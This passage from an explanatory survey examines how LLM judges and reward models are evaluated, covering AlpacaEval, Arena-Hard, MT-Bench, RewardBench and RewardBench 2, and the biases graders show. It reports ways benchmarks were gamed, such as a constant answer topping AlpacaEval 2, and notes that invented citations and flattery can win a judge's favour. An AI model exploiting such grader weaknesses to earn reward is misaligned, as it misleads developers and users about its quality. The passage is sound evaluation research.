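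Li and colleagues also tried different judges with the same prompts and baseline. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. A developer's model could move up or down the leaderboard just because the judge changed. The human votes give a reason to prefer some judges over others. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini raised the correlation to 0.97. This supports the proxy view, at least where human votes exist and the benchmark's designers act on them.

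A model's win rate depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. The AlpacaEval entry labelled "GPT-4" fell from 95.3% in the first version to 23.6% in the second, mostly because the new baseline was much stronger. A new baseline can also change the order of the models, which does more harm than shifting all the scores equally. This can happen when pairwise preferences are circular, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Feuer and colleagues varied the components of Arena-Hard separately and found that the baseline and the judge's template had the largest effects.

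### The evidence for trusting the judges

Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models, and collected about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 and a human picked the same answer in 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two humans did so in 81%. GPT-4 agreed with the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors 87% of the time. All three figures exclude ties. The researchers had expected a language model to be a reasonable substitute for people because developers often train such models on human preferences.

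AlpacaEval's developers ran a similar test with four crowdworkers for each of about 650 instructions. Their first GPT-4 judge matched the crowdworkers' majority choice in 69.2% of cases, while a single crowdworker matched the majority of the other three in 65.7%. The judge cost $13.60 per thousand comparisons and the crowdworkers $300, which largely explains why the method spread.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Suppose that on every question, each person picks the majority answer with probability 0.9. Two people then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A judge that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, however good the minority's reasons are. Zheng and colleagues interpret the 85% as a sign that GPT-4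 follows the majority.

The human votes were also less independent of the judge than a reference standard ideally should be. When a participant in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. Participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have detected errors that people had missed, or its explanations may simply have been persuasive.

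AlpacaEval owes much of its authority to how closely its ranking of models matches Chatbot Arena's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Li and colleagues advertise a correlation of 98.6% for Arena-Hard, calculated after removing the effects of length and formatting from both the judge's verdicts and the human votes. Without that adjustment, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's general English ranking was 93.2%.

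These benchmarks agree less well with tests that have known correct answers. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of such tests. Chatbot Arena's human votes also correlated only moderately with LiveBench and HELM, at 0.65 and 0.68, so the judge isn't the only cause. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and warn that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to whether an answer is true.

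### What an average leaves out

Contested cases, in which reasonable people disagree or two good principles conflict, matter most when deciding whether a judge can replace a written specification. A judge can have high average agreement with people and still disagree with them in most of these cases. Suppose 90% of comparisons are easy and 10% are contested, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the easy ones but only 40% of the contested ones. Overall agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, the same as the MT-Bench figure.

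The MT-Bench figures also leave out many of the closest comparisons. The 85% covers only comparisons in which both the human and GPT-4 picked a winner, and GPT-4 counted as undecided if its choice changed with the order of the answers. This excluded 484 of 1,343 first-turn comparisons, or 36%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 63% of the time on first turns and 67% on second turns. Chance agreement would be 33%. With ties excluded, agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Researchers who compare two versions of a training method usually have closely matched models.

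Later judges still had trouble with close calls. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o compare the answers of 15 models with the GPT-4 baselines. When they swapped the order of the answers, its verdict changed in 58.3% of cases on AlpacaEval's instructions and 50.7% on Arena-Hard's. They suggest that the answers were too similar or that GPT-4o was effectively guessing. Swapping or randomising the order stops a position bias from favouring one model overall, but it doesn't make the verdict on an individual pair reliable. A model's win rate can therefore be fairly stable even if the judge's verdicts on half of the prompts are not.

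LLM judges can also be inaccurate on hard questions. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which pairs correct with incorrect answers to difficult questions, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's prompt was only 57% accurate overall. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) report in *Judging the Judges* that judges with high percentage agreement can still assign very different scores.

A match between rankings is even weaker evidence about particular answers. AlpacaEval's developers tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an earlier GPT-4 judge. Yet when each was used to rank nine models, the GPT-4 judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, and the length rule's had 0.27. These correlations are rough because there were so few models, but they show that the two kinds of agreement are only loosely connected.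 Liu and colleagues built a benchmark that ranks models by how well they judge other models' answers, without grading any answers the models write themselves. It matched human rankings about as well as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard did. A benchmark can therefore produce a good ranking by measuring general ability, without checking whether a policy's answers are honest or safe.

A judge's faults can also stay hidden when they affect all models equally. Suppose a judge rewards flattery and people don't, but all current models flatter equally. The judge's ranking can still match the human one perfectly, because flattery gives no model an advantage. Once a developer trains for the judge's score, more flattery means a higher rank. Dubois and colleagues make the same point about length, which can predict human preferences at first and then predict them less well as developers optimise for the metric.

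### From measure to target

AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing the Alpaca model. Its documentation still recommends it for model development and advises against using it for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. Its developers originally did not control for length because human raters, like the LLM judge, favoured longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they found that models could exploit the judge's preference for length far more than they probably could have exploited that of human raters.

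Researchers soon used these benchmarks as evidence of better alignment. Feuer and colleagues say that many papers on preference optimisation, the family of training methods that includes DPO, report only or mainly LLM-judge benchmarks. They cite four from 2024, including the papers that introduced SimPO and ORPO, two alternatives to DPO. Between them, the four abstracts claim better instruction following, less harm, better reasoning, more accurate answers and higher-quality writing. The claim of less harm is surprising, because the benchmarks' own creators say that the benchmarks neglect safety or do not measure risk. In response, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench, a collection of tests with known answers, and found no correlation between judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following.

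The same practice continued with later methods. *RainbowPO* (2024) combines several improvements to DPO into one method and evaluates it on AlpacaEval 2 with the default judge template. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a table of published results, lists three scores from September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B: 44 as released, 47.5 after training with a baseline method, and 55.6 after training with a new method called RLBFF. A researcher choosing between the two methods on these numbers would choose RLBFF, and the judge's standard would influence every model later trained with RLBFF. The choice could still be good if the judge is right about what makes the answers better.

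A higher MT-Bench score may reflect a narrow change. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on just 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Training on about 77 times as much text raised it only to 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the small dataset raised the score from 35.2 to 37.3, and the large one raised it to 47.1. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly. The improvement was real in a sense, since people may prefer that style too and clear answers are more useful than rambling ones, but it wasn't mainly an improvement in knowledge.

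Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the rankings when AlpacaEval began correcting for answer length. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers exploiting the benchmark's preference for long answers, though they do not show that anyone did so deliberately. The correction also supports the proxy view, since the benchmark's maintainers noticed a fault and reduced it. The benchmark could still be gamed, however. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a constant answer unrelated to the question could reach a top-ranked 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

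### Use in 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. Arena-Hard v2 shows the clearest signs of current use. NeMo Skills added support for it in January 2026, and Wizwand's table includes results from the same month that compare training methods. In November 2025, Liu and colleagues still described AlpacaEval and the original Arena-Hard as widely used. These are signs of use in research, and it is unclear how much the leading developers still rely on any of these benchmarks to choose between candidate models.

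AlpacaEval 2 has largely replaced the first version, which users now have to change a setting to run. MT-Bench became less useful as models improved. In April 2024, Li and colleagues compared the scores of 20 leading models on three benchmarks. The scores differed by more than the margin of error for 22.6% of model pairs on MT-Bench, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. Since MT-Bench could not separate most pairs of strong models in 2024, it is unlikely to help much with those of 2026.

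A judge can stay in use longer than the models it was meant to rank. EvalScope, an open evaluation toolkit, still offers AlpacaEval without the length correction and with a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 as the default judge. Keeping the judge fixed makes new scores comparable with old ones, but a researcher who accepts the default in 2026 selects new policies by the standard of a model that is almost three years old.

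## What does a high RewardBench score show?

The benchmarks in the previous section use graders to compare policies, but developers also need to compare the graders. They can do this directly by training a policy with each reward model and seeing which policy turns out best, but this is slow and expensive. RewardBench is a cheaper substitute that requires no training. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced it as the first benchmark for reward models and tested more than 80 of them.

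Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The 2,985 items fall into four sections, which count equally despite their different sizes. A fifth section, taken from older preference datasets, has half the weight of the others, partly because its labels are noisy.

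| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | better answer from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench | clearly worse answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | answer that follows the prompt | similar or more polished answer that follows it less well |
| Safety | 740 | refusal, or help with a harmless request | harmful answer, or needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct code or maths | faulty code or maths |

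### Where the labels come from

For the Chat section, Lambert and colleagues reused answers from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. One group of 100 pairs compares GPT-4 Turbo's answers with those of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. The MT-Bench pairs are based on ratings by GPT-4, that benchmark's judge. The easiest pairs match an answer rated 10 with one rated 1, while the hardest, which belong to Chat Hard, match a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. People checked the pairs, but GPT-4's ratings had already determined which ones they saw. A reward model that does well on these pairs therefore agrees with the judge described in the previous section, at least where that judge rated the two answers differently.

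Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a collection of pairs meant to fool LLM judges. In many of them, the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different prompt. Starling-RM-34B, one of the larger reward models, agreed with the label on 91.9% of Chat Hard's MT-Bench pairs. On the LLMBar pairs made from similar prompts, it agreed on only 31.3%, so it usually scored the answer to the wrong prompt higher.

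The Reasoning labels are the most objective. Most of these items pair a correct program with a buggy version that often differs by only one or two tokens. The maths items pair a human-written reference solution with an incorrect model-written one, so a reward model might pass some of them by detecting the human author's style instead of the mistake.

People don't always agree with RewardBench's labels. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the competing benchmark *RMB*, had three annotators compare a random sample of RewardBench's answer pairs. The annotators agreed with the labels on 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 89.1% of the harmlessness pairs. Several reward models score above 97% on RewardBench's Chat section, so they probably match that section's labels more closely than these annotators would.

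### What counts as a proper refusal

In 490 of the 740 Safety pairs, the chosen answer refuses a request and the rejected one complies. In the other 250, the request is harmless but contains alarming words, and the chosen answer helps. If every pair counts equally, a reward model that always prefers refusing scores 66%, and one that always prefers complying scores 34%.

The subscores are more useful than the average. UltraRM-13B preferred the helpful answer in 94.8% of the harmless cases but preferred the refusal for only 18% of the dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite weakness, at 41.6% and 93%. ArmoRM, the leading open model at the time, reached 87.2% and 93%.

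Small decisions about preference data can shift the balance between a model's Safety and Chat scores. The alpha and beta versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot, differ only in how its developers filtered the preference data. Alpha scored 74.3 on Safety and 91.6 on Chat, while beta scored 61.0 and 95.3. Lambert and colleagues link the difference in Safety scores to the removal of refusals. RewardBench can also score chatbots like these, because a model trained with DPO implies a reward for each answer.

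Zhou and colleagues object that RewardBench treats harmlessness as a choice between refusing and complying. Harmless answers can differ in quality. For example, a person who mentions self-harm needs some care as well as a refusal. A developer whose written specification requires such care could not tell from the Safety score whether a reward model would favour it.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

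Several of the same researchers released a harder version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a year later. It gives the reward model one correct answer and three incorrect ones for most prompts, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version.

The first version also took prompts from tests that developers use to evaluate finished policies. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in the new version are unpublished questions from real users, and the team checked all of them for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own. Malik and colleagues see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

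The new benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and ties. The ties section uses questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. In training, a strong preference for "red" over "green" would make the policy's answers less varied without making them more correct.

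Simple programs check whether an answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. Many other labels depend on language models. For factual accuracy, the team kept only the items where GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which answer was correct, which removed roughly 30%. GPT-4o assigned the safety labels using rubrics adapted from CoCoNot, a published scheme for when models should decline requests, and the researchers then checked every example by hand. Using models to check graders raises a regress problem, which is covered in a later section.

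In one safety example, a user asks for detailed instructions for a homemade tattoo gun. The correct answer is a refusal that cites the risk of infection and scarring, and the three incorrect ones explain how to build it. Some developers would probably prefer a guide with hygiene warnings, since the user would mainly be risking harm to themselves. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid such disputes by excluding subjective matters, underspecified requests and requests that treat the model as human. These exclusions make the labels easier to defend, but they remove many of the prompts on which users disagree and written specifications differ. Even on the remaining prompts, one fixed label cannot represent the preferences of two users who want different things.

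### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not yet know whether RewardBench scores predict usefulness in RLHF. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using nine popular, high-scoring reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-ranked answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, then trained a copy of the Llama model on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes over six days comparing the nine trained policies and three unmodified models.

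Among these top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with a lower rating for the trained policy. The ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, which on the usual Elo scale means the best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained Llama model's 1178, but those differences were within the margin of error.

The negative correlation is limited evidence because, as Frick and colleagues acknowledge, it comes from nine reward models, one base model and one training method. Choosing only top models also narrows the range of scores, so the remaining differences could be mostly noise or tuning to the benchmark. RewardBench might still separate good reward models from bad ones.

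Frick and colleagues proposed their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), whose scores correlated at 0.77 with the ratings of the trained policies. Its best predictor was a reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. This comparison favours PPE, because the votes used to test the reward models came from the same website as those used to rank the policies. More generally, a reward model's scores on its weakest types of prompt predicted the policies' ratings better than its average score did. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

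Zhou and colleagues used best-of-N selection instead of training. A policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. They then measured the quality of the selected answers on three external benchmarks. RewardBench's ranking of the reward models correlated poorly with these results, while the ranking from their own benchmark correlated positively. The comparison is not fully independent, because GPT-4 labeled their benchmark and also judges the answers in Arena-Hard, one of the three external tests.

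In the same study, the top ten reward models' rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. A single average can therefore give similar scores to reward models with opposite strengths.

### The on-policy condition

In the most informative test, Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same policy separately with each of 17 reward models. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is from the Allen Institute for AI's open Tulu family and averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

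| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones that matched the policy | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork's preference data | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made hardly any difference to the policy. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. The correlation between benchmark score and policy performance is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO results level off once a reward model is reasonably good.

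They call the matched reward models on-policy. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means that training uses the current policy's own answers, but here it means that the reward model started from the policy itself or a later version of it. The nine were also trained on preference data covering the prompts that PPO would use. The match has to be close. The reward model with the highest score was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as the Tulu policy and differs only in its later training, yet it raised the policy's average by just 0.4 points.

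The original RewardBench would have misled a developer even more clearly. All five mismatched reward models scored higher on it (87.1 to 89.3) than all nine matched ones (76.2 to 85.9). Choosing the highest-scoring one would have produced a policy that averaged 56.4 instead of about 60. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model rather than download the finished reward model.

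High RewardBench 2 scores predicted good results in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers per prompt, and the correlation between the models' scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. The answers came from the relatively weak Tulu policy because stronger models gave too many correct answers for the choice to matter much. But a reward model that selects answers well does not necessarily work well in training. Of the 17 reward models in the PPO test, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct selected answers best, yet training with them raised the policy's average score by at most 2.3 points.

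The levelling-off in PPO does not show that the nine reward models led to policies with the same values. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which tends to reduce differences, and an average over nine tasks can hide differences in tone, candour or willingness to refuse. Two policies that average 60 could behave quite differently when a user asks for praise.

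### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, while training also depends on the size of the gap and on how often the policy writes each answer. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, giving the better one with probability p, and the reward model scores that answer d points higher. The average reward rises with the log-odds of the better answer at a rate of:

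p × (1 − p) × d

The variance of the reward, which measures how much scores differ across the policy's own answers, is:

p × (1 − p) × d²

If p is 0.5 and d is 2, the rate is 0.5 and the variance is 1. If d is 0.02, the rate falls to 0.005 and the variance to 0.0001, so the policy starts to improve a hundred times more slowly. The reward model is perfectly accurate in both cases. The rate is also small if d is 2 but the policy gives the better answer only once in a thousand tries, because that answer then rarely appears in training.

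*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. When a reward model's scores for the initial policy's answers have low variance, both its own reward and the true reward rise slowly during training. A more accurate reward model can therefore be a worse teacher than a less accurate one with higher variance. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since the same reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's. No benchmark that tests reward models without the policy can detect this.

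Multiplying every score by a hundred would fix the example with the tiny gap, but it would not help a reward model that clearly separates different chatbots' answers and barely distinguishes among the policy's own. This kind of low variance could partly explain why mismatched reward models did badly with PPO. It cannot explain the negative correlation that Frick and colleagues found, because their DPO pairs recorded only the reward model's ranking of the answers, not the size of the gaps between scores.

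Another explanation is that the benchmark pairs are easier than the choices a reward model faces in training. Telling GPT-4 Turbo's answer from Alpaca's requires much less judgement than choosing among 16 answers from the same model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a related gap. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers. The correlation was only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted, which left just the differences between answers to the same prompt.

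The drop occurred because some prompts got low scores for every answer in both the judge's ratings and the reference labels. This agreement raises the overall correlation but does not help pick the best answer to a particular prompt. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

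Ties caused much of the trouble. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. The pairs included 500 easy ones, and the gain was less reliable in stricter tests with four answers. Landesberg did not measure effects on training.

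RewardBench compares answers to the same prompt, so it avoids the simplest form of this error. But its average can still hide weak judgement on close calls, and so can the agreement figures for MT-Bench.

### How judges age

New models produce answers that are close in quality and unlike those older graders were trained on. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained LLM judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard maths problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Every test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising the better model.

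Judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of base model and training method. At least part of the drop came from the training data, because judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them. Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Judges trained on newer answers mostly coped with older ones too, scoring from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above judges trained on the older answers. All the judges lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

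These results concern LLM judges and problems with known answers, but reward models probably become outdated in a similar way. RewardBench is also dated. Its Chat section uses answers from Alpaca, Llama 2 and text-davinci-003, and much of RewardBench 2 relies on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reward model that reliably identifies these models' mistakes may still miss the mistakes of a policy trained in 2026.

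### What the score certifies

A high RewardBench score shows that a reward model usually agrees with the labels about which of the benchmark's answers are better. Those labels may not match any developer's written specification, and a policy trained with the reward model may still be poor. Malik and colleagues call good accuracy a prerequisite for strong RLHF training but not a guarantee of it.

Very low scores are more informative. The reward model that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 had learned from deliberately reversed preferences, and training with it cut the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. A developer who ran the benchmark first would have rejected that reward model. This supports the proxy view for gross errors, since a test that takes little compute can expose them before they affect a policy. The benchmark gives a developer little basis for choosing between two good reward models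 with different priorities.

Lambert and colleagues released their tools so that others could add data to check a particular property. Developers could use them to test a reward model against their own specification, with answers sampled from the policy they are about to train. If the specification forbids flattery, the chosen answers could be candid assessments of weak business plans and the rejected ones flattering assessments of the same plans.

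## What do graders reward besides quality?

A grader can get a comparison wrong because it misjudges quality, for instance when it cannot solve the maths problem it is marking, or because it responds to something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) count only the second kind of error as bias, which they define as a systematic shift in verdicts when irrelevant features change but the quality of both answers stays the same. Applying this definition requires deciding which features are irrelevant, which is easy for order and much harder for length.

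### How researchers isolate a bias

Good answers are often longer, tidier and more confident than bad ones, so a judge that prefers long answers may be responding to their quality rather than their length. To separate the two, researchers write pairs of answers and control how they differ.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which shares its title with the paper by Thakur and colleagues, tested five judges, mostly on pairs of answers of equal quality. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. An unbiased judge should call each equal-quality pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it prefers the other answer. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference.

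JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, starts instead from pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. It tests 11 LLM judges and 7 reward models for 12 biases. For biases of style and tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the relevant feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. The table gives the flip rate for the five biases discussed here, which is the percentage of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

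| Bias | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Seven reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 52.8 | not applicable |
| Length | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 66.0 | 12.5 to 38.2 |
| Formatting | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 41.1 | 20.4 to 50.2 |
| Confident tone | 5.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 35.3 | 6.3 to 28.1 |
| Agreement with the user | 8.1 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 39.7 | 10.5 to 20.5 |

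Reward models have no figure for order because they score each answer separately.

The lower rates include a good deal of noise. Across all 12 biases, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of bias. The researchers kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. This removed rewrites that had changed the quality, but it also removed any that had biased Gemini's own verdict. Only 304 of 500 formatting pairs and 291 of 500 length pairs remained, so the true rates for these two biases may be higher.

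An accurate grader can still be biased. Two of the reward models, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, judged 83% of the original pairs correctly. One then lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%. A benchmark that reports only accuracy, as RewardBench does, would score them as equal.

### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias in 2023 by having GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each first-turn question in MT-Bench. Each judge compared the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, partly because it was biased towards the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, that figure fell to 11%.

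Soumik's five judges had position biases of at most 0.04 on pairs of identical answers. This is an easy test, because Zheng and colleagues had found that even the judges of 2023 always called identical answers a tie. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that position bias has almost disappeared.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges on MT-Bench's real pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. Ignoring ties, 12.5 points means one position wins 62.5% of comparisons and the other 37.5%, a score of 0.25 on Soumik's scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore looks at least six times as biased on real pairs as on identical ones.

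Position bias has nearly disappeared in some current judges but not in others. Norman and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with their built-in reasoning switched off, and these models may do better with it on. Running a judge repeatedly doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.99 out of 1 for agreement with itself because it favoured the same position every time.

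### Length

Length bias is a preference for the longer answer when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and inserted the rephrased copy before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

Soumik paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that elaborated without adding facts. Llama 3.3 70B (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) leaned towards the longer version, while GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version (−0.12), but only by six pairs out of 50. In another 25 pairs, the shorter version was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges correctly chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so a judge can have good reasons for preferring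 a longer answer.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in MT-Bench's unaltered answers. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including the three that favoured padding in Soumik's test. This is puzzling because AlpacaEval's developers found that people chose the longer answer more often than not, so even an unbiased judge that agrees with people should show some correlation. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one judging prompt and one measure of length. The controlled pairs are better evidence, and JudgeBiasBench also found substantial length bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it too in judges that handle images as well as text, and those judges were more vulnerable to length than to order.

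### Formatting

The largest biases Soumik found concerned markdown, the notation chatbots use to produce headings, bullet points and bold type. Each pair of texts presented the same content once in markdown and once as plain prose. The bias scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't obviously a fault. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 53%, while the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to give a precise human figure, but chance is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap between 57% and 97%.

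Formatting has much less effect when one answer is wrong. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added step headings and typeset equations to incorrect maths solutions and left the correct ones as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution in 97.6% of 500 pairs, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in 95.2%, and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. The judges differ between the two studies, but the results are compatible if formatting matters mainly when answers are similar in quality. Formatting would still have a lot of influence in training, where the grader often compares such answers from the same policy.

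### Confident tone and false authority

To test for confidence bias, Yin and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They rewrote wrong answers with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and right answers with phrases such as "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, and the other two judges about 92% to 93%.

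Invented citations misled the judges far more often. When the wrong answer cited a made-up study or institution, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b, and 51.0% for Gemma 4, which is about what guessing would give. Both tests drew on TruthfulQA, so ignorance of the facts probably does not explain the difference. A policy trained with such a judge could earn reward by citing sources that don't exist.

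### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic grader prefers answers that agree with or flatter the user, regardless of the facts. In an example from JudgeBiasBench, a user believes 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and a biased judge prefers the answer "You are absolutely correct" to a correction.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest flip rate on the benchmark's 295 sycophancy pairs, at 8.1%. Qwen3-8B reached 26.9%, and Auto-J-13B, an open model fine-tuned for judging, reached 50.3%. The reward models ranged from 10.5% to 20.5%. Even the low rates may understate the problem, because a flip requires flattery to overturn a correct verdict. Much less flattery might decide between two equally accurate assessments of a business plan that differ in warmth. The figures also predate the current models, and neither Yin and colleagues nor Norman and colleagues, who did test 2026 models, measured sycophancy.

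### What decides the overall verdict?

Tests of single biases do not show how much weight a judge gives to style compared with accuracy or safety. Feuer and colleagues studied this with Arena-Hard and their own SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, for a total of 152,380 items. SOS-Bench reports separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which stand in for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The match is loose, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because a model may know the truth and still not tell it.

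They compared models before and after training with DPO, using three starting datasets. The table shows the change in points.

| Starting dataset | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
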